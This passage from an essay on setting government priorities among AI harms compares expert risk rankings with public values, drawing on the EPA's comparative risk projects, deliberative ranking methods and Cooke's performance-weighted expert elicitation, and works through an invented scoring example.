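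How organisers divide harms into items can change the ranking. *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis* (Konisky, 2001) compared US projects that ranked environmental problems. One project split outdoor air pollution into three items, while Vermont and a county in Ohio treated it as one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-enabled fraud has a size of 60 and hiring bias 30. If the organisers list voice cloning, fake investment sites and romance scams separately, at 20 each, hiring bias moves to the top even though no harm has changed in size.

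Governments have to make these choices, but they can make them openly. They can let the public and affected groups comment on the list of harms and the kinds of damage before experts start scoring. Experts can then score deaths, financial losses and violations of rights separately, so that the questionnaire doesn't require anyone to decide how many dollars equal a death.

### Who may weigh the harms

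The argument's strongest claim is that experts have no special authority over values. Years of work on machine learning don't qualify anyone to tell other people how much privacy they should give up for safety. Judges and moral philosophers may have thought harder about such trade-offs than most voters, but they can explain any good reasons they have, and voters can accept or reject them.

A survey of public values shouldn't necessarily settle a government's priorities. The public has no single set of values, and a majority may give little weight to harms that fall on other people. Frederick Allen, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987) whether a danger to relatively few people, from an identifiable source, was enough to justify a high priority and a generous share of the money. The law already protects some minorities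 from the majority's preferences, for instance by banning discrimination in hiring, so a government should apply the public's weighting of harms only within those limits.

People's values may also shift with the facts they hear. A person who has just read that a cyberattack might kill thousands may give deaths more weight than before. She may have learned what was at stake, or the figure may have caught her attention. If a government asks for weights before people see any estimates, it avoids this problem, but people don't know what they are weighing. If it asks afterwards, the experts' presentation can influence the weights, and participants can adjust them until the harm they most want prioritised ranks first.

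To test the weights at little expense, organisers could randomly split the sample. Both halves would read about the possible sizes of each kind of damage, but only one half would be told which harm causes which damage. If the two halves gave similar weights, officials could be fairly confident that people weren't choosing weights to favour a particular harm.

### Other ways to divide the decision

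Some people would let experts do the weighing too. This is roughly Sunstein's view, since he blames much of the gap between lay and expert opinion on error. The best support for it comes from dangers the public hasn't noticed yet. In polls from 1984 to 1986, Americans ranked global warming last of 15 environmental problems, while EPA staff ranked it high for damage to nature. The staff were right to take it seriously, and a government that had followed the polls would have done nothing. Loss of control over AI may be a similar case. But the EPA staff were useful because they saw a fact that others had missed, and they didn't need authority over values to do that.

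Fishkin's deliberative polls suggest that a government could instead let informed citizens judge the whole question, including the facts. Nobody would have to separate facts from values, and participants could challenge an expert's unstated assumptions. But they can't improve much on an expert's probability estimate in a weekend, and the objections about who attends and whom the result binds apply to any such panel. Their judgment is most useful on trade-offs they can understand without specialist training.

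A third view is that public opinion matters only as a limit on what is politically workable. Ministers take expert advice, use polls to find out what voters would refuse to accept, decide, and answer for the decision at the next election. This approach is realistic about what polls measure, and it recognises that elected ministers have an authority that survey respondents lack. On AI, however, the limit excludes very little, because most voters accept nearly every safety measure pollsters describe. The approach also treats people's sense of fairness as an obstacle to manage. William Ruckelshaus, who twice headed the EPA, said that responsibility for decisions about risk "must be shared with the American people", by which he meant more than avoiding decisions they would object to.

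Each of these views describes part of the decision better than the standard argument does. A government could put a harm on the agenda when experts warn about it, even if the public is not worried. It could use public judgments to decide how much weight to give each kind of damage, and polls to judge whether a measure would survive politically. Several methods for doing parts of this already have a track record.

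### The EPA compares two rankings

In 1986 the EPA's administrator, Lee Thomas, asked his staff to compare the risks from the major environmental problems, since the agency couldn't deal with all of them at once. This led to the EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987). *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) describes the method. About 75 managers and experts spent some nine months on 31 problems, ranking them separately for cancer, other health effects, damage to nature, and "welfare" effects such as damaged materials and poor visibility. They did not weigh the four types of risk against each other or combine the four rankings.

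The experts had to guess more than they expected. For hazardous air pollutants, they had reasonably good data on about 30 chemicals and little or nothing on hundreds or thousands of others. The 30 might have accounted for only a small part of the danger, or the agency might have studied them first because they were the worst. No measurement could settle this, so the staff used their judgment. Morgenstern describes the project as expert opinion rather than objective, quantitative analysis, although the participants were confident in the final rankings. The same problem affects records of AI incidents, because nobody knows how typical the recorded ones are.

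EPA staff then compared their rankings with polls by the Roper Organization.

| Problem | Public ranking, of 15 | EPA experts' view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1 | Medium to low |
| Outdoor air pollution | 4 | High to medium |
| Pesticides in food | 7 | High to medium |
| Indoor air pollution | 10 | High for health, low for nature and welfare |
| Global warming | 15 | Low for health, high for nature and welfare |

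Part of the gap came from information that the experts had and the public lacked, and part came from what each group counted. The experts estimated national totals, and few people lived near a waste site. The experts also deliberately left out the kinds of qualities that Slovic studied, such as whether a risk was familiar, fair or voluntary. Roper's figures suggest that people weren't just afraid for themselves. While 76% called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health.

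The agency's actual priorities were closer to public opinion than to its experts' estimates. Morgenstern didn't think this was necessarily wrong. Industrial water pollution, for instance, looked like a small risk partly because the agency had spent years controlling it, and it might grow again if the effort stopped. Similarly, if banks have kept voice-cloning fraud down by spending heavily on checks, a ranking of the remaining harm will make that spending look unnecessary.

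The study also did not assess how far the agency could reduce each risk or at what cost. Morgenstern says this kept the project manageable and made it less threatening to the participants, who ran the programmes. He suspected that money would do more good if spent on neglected high risks, because the first steps against a problem are usually the cheapest, but he had no analysis to prove it.

According to Konisky, the study did not immediately change public perceptions or move money within the agency. Congress had set much of the EPA's agenda in law and did not accept more urgent problems as an excuse for missing a goal. The next administrator, William Reilly, raised the issue of whether science should play a larger part in setting priorities, and EPA Journal (1991) then discussed it. All ten of the agency's regional offices and more than thirty states and municipalities later completed their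 own projects. *Comparative Risk*, an encyclopedia article, names Washington state's project as the one that most influenced law and policy.

The method worked less well as a formula. In Senate testimony, the EPA said that it did not use comparative risk as a "mechanistic way" of ordering its priorities and most likely never would. Opponents of regulation also used the EPA's report to argue for requiring cost-benefit analysis of every environmental protection. A government that ranks AI harms should expect companies to cite low rankings when they oppose regulation.

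The EPA had done the part of the work that called for experts, which was to score problems on four kinds of damage. Nobody weighted the four kinds against each other, and no problem ranked relatively high on all of them. Whether global warming came near the top or the bottom therefore depended on how much one cared about nature compared with health, and the experts deliberately took no position on that.

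### Analysis and deliberation together

*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, argues in its chapter *Deliberation* that understanding a risk takes both analysis and deliberation, and that both matter in each of the tasks involved. On this view, affected people should help decide what to study and keep discussing the results with the experts as the work proceeds.

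Involving the public from the start deals with hidden value judgements better than strictly separating the work of the public and experts. A farmer or job applicant can point out that a scale omits what worries her most while analysts can still add it. But the process is slow and gives organised interests more chances to influence it.

There is little evidence on how well this approach works. The report's appendix, the National Academies' *Six Cases in Risk Analysis and Characterization*, describes real decisions, but the committee said it wasn't presenting any of them as a successful characterisation of risk, and some were controversial. The cases illustrate a principle but don't test it against a cheaper alternative, such as publishing the experts' estimates and holding a consultation.

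### Ranking risks in small groups

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University turned the same general idea into a repeatable procedure. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) criticised earlier rankings because the categories varied widely and nobody had checked whether the results were valid or reproducible. In their method, each participant reads a short summary of every risk, and all the summaries cover the same attributes, such as expected deaths, the worst possible event, and how well scientists understand the danger.

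Participants then rank the risks themselves. They also say how much each attribute matters, and the organisers use these answers to calculate a second ranking. If someone ranks a risk third but her own weights place it eighth, she has to think about why. She may have forgotten something, or the list of attributes may omit something she cares about. The group then discusses and ranks the risks. Finally, participants rank the risks once more on their own, so they can disagree with the group.

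Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested this on 218 risk managers, who ranked the health and safety risks to students at a fictitious school. Participants' direct rankings agreed reasonably well with those calculated from the weights they gave each attribute. The rankings were also similar across individuals and groups, even where people disagreed about how much each attribute mattered, so a ministry may not have to resolve every dispute about values before agreeing on a ranking.

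This ranking method probably applies less well to AI. People with different values will agree on a ranking if the worst risks are bad in most respects, but the EPA's experts found no risk that was high on all their measures. Agreement and consistency were also lower for a set of high-variance risks, and loss of control over AI is extremely uncertain. In 2012, 26 people ranked ten threats to the United States in workshops that used this method. One of the three groups ranked a terrorist nuclear explosion first and another ranked it sixth, largely because they disagreed about how likely it was.

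*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compares the method with a nationally representative survey on homeland security risks. The workshop rankings were more informed and showed less evidence of bias, which is partly to be expected because participants had spent hours with the material. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security used an extended form of the method to prioritise threats that cross the country's borders, from terrorism to drug smuggling and agricultural pests. A government can therefore apply it to very different harms. However, the workshop groups are too small to represent a population, and their rankings depend on the quality of the summaries they read.

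### Testing experts before combining them

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method for deciding whose estimates deserve more weight. Each expert answers the government's questions and some test questions from the same field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each test question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.

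Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain the two scores that follow. Statistical accuracy is, roughly, the probability that an expert with honest ranges would miss as badly as this one did. If the ranges really are right 90% of the time, the chance of missing at least four of ten answers is only about 1.3%, so an expert who does that gets a very low score. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, because an expert who answers "between zero and a billion" is always right and never helpful. Then

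weight of an expert = statistical accuracy × informativeness

and experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight at all.

Cooke's method combines the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their best guesses, which makes a large difference. If one expert is nearly sure that the answer lies between 0 and 1 and another that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both think is wrong. In another case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the true figure was 200. The average of their median estimates was 533, but the median of the combined distribution was quite close to the true figure, even with every expert weighted equally.

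Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They weighted experts by their performance on about 80% of each study's test questions and checked the weights on the rest. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two approaches were equally good, the chance of such a result would be below one in five million.

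It is less clear how much performance weighting helps. On the questions held back, the performance-weighted combinations were somewhat less statistically accurate than the equal-weighted ones, with average scores of 0.43 and 0.54, and did better overall because their ranges were narrower. Compared with a plain average of best guesses, the error was 1.65 times smaller with performance weights and 1.46 times smaller with equal weights. (The paper describes the first figure as a 65% reduction in error, but it is about 39%.) Around three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly, and the rest from testing the experts. A ministry that can't find good test questions can still get most of the benefit by weighting the experts equally.

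The evidence also comes largely from Cooke, who invented the method. An early check by another researcher, Robert Clemen, found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two later analyses by other researchers reached conflicting results. Colson and Cooke attribute some of this to the checks leaving out one test question at a time, which they argue is unfair to performance weighting. Their explanation is plausible, and the newer studies are better documented, but an independent replication would be more useful than another count by Cooke.

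For AI, the method suits quantities that will soon be known, such as next year's reported fraud losses or the number of hospitals that suffer a serious cyberattack. It helps much less with catastrophic risks because, according to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has yet worked out how to extend weights from short-term track records to long-term questions. An expert who predicts fraud well may have no special insight into whether people will lose control of AI, so officials should report experts' disagreement on that question instead of using weights to remove it.

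### A worked example

Suppose a ministry has asked experts to score three AI harms from 0 to 100 on each of three kinds of damage. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Harm | Money | Deaths | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Cyberattack | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Hiring bias | 10 | 0 | 90 |

The public supplies a weight for each kind of damage, and the weights add up to 1. The total for a harm is

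total = (money weight × money score) + (deaths weight × deaths score) + (rights weight × rights score)

Some people care most about deaths and give the three criteria weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, with the 0.5 on deaths. Cyberattack then scores 0.3 × 60 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 55, fraud scores 28 and hiring bias scores 21. Others care most about rights and use weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, with the 0.6 on rights. Hiring bias then ranks first with 56, followed by cyberattack with 32 and fraud with 28.

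Now suppose a sceptical expert argues that the cyberattack score for deaths should be 30, not 70. Settling this factual dispute might take a year of research. But with the weights that emphasise deaths, cyberattack drops to 35 and still comes first. With the weights that emphasise rights, it drops to 24 and hiring bias is still far ahead. So the top priority depends on values, not on which score is right. The dispute would matter if the ministry could tackle two harms, because fraud would overtake cyberattack for second place with the weights that emphasise rights.

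It would also matter to people whose values lie in between. With weights of 0.25, 0.4 and 0.35, cyberattack scores 46.5 if its deaths score is 70 and 30.5 if it is 30, while hiring bias scores 34 in both cases. Before paying for more research, officials should run this calculation with the highest and lowest scores that serious experts defend and the whole range of weights that the public gives. They should then spend their research money on the disagreements that change which risk ranks first.

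Averaging participants' weights can hide disagreement between them. If half the participants chose the first set of weights and half chose the second, cyberattack would lead hiring bias by 43.5 to 38.5 on average, even though each half put a different harm first by more than 20 points. Publishing the share of participants whose weights put each harm first is more informative.

People also can't choose meaningful weights unless they know what the scales stand for. Suppose 100 points stand for $100 billion on the money scale and 10,000 deaths on the deaths scale. One point is then $1 billion or 100 deaths, so weights of 0.3 for money and 0.5 for deaths imply that a death is as bad as losing about $16.7 million. If 100 points stood for a million deaths instead, the same weights would value a death at about $167,000. A participant who chose these weights only because she thinks deaths matter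 more than money would not know that she had agreed to either value. Organisers should show people the exchange rate that their weights imply and let them revise the weights.

The totals still show only how large each harm is. Experts and the people who would have to carry out a measure should estimate how much of the harm it would remove and at what cost. Ministers then decide, and if they depart from the result, they can say which score, weight or cost they disagree with.

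### What to use each kind of evidence for

| Evidence | Use it for | Do not infer | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | What worries people, which measures they would accept, and trends | How likely a harm is, or where it should rank | The full questionnaire and how the pollster found respondents |
| Stakeholder consultation | Finding harms, practical obstacles and likely opponents | The share of the public that holds a view | Who replied, who is missing, and how many used a template |
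| One-off expert survey | The range of specialist opinion | That the median date or probability is a fact | The definition of the harm, the response rate and the question format |
| Delphi study | Experts' reasons, and the disagreements that remain after discussion | That agreement means accuracy | What the severity scale treats as equal, and who rated which harm |
| Elicitation weighted by accuracy | Near-term quantities, such as fraud losses | That good short-term forecasters are right about distant catastrophes | Whether the test questions resemble the real ones |
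| Deliberative poll | Informed views on proposals, and weights for kinds of damage | A mandate from people who did not take part | The briefing, the control group and who turned up |
| Risk-ranking workshop | Why people rank harms differently | How the whole population would rank them | The risk summaries and how the organisers chose participants |
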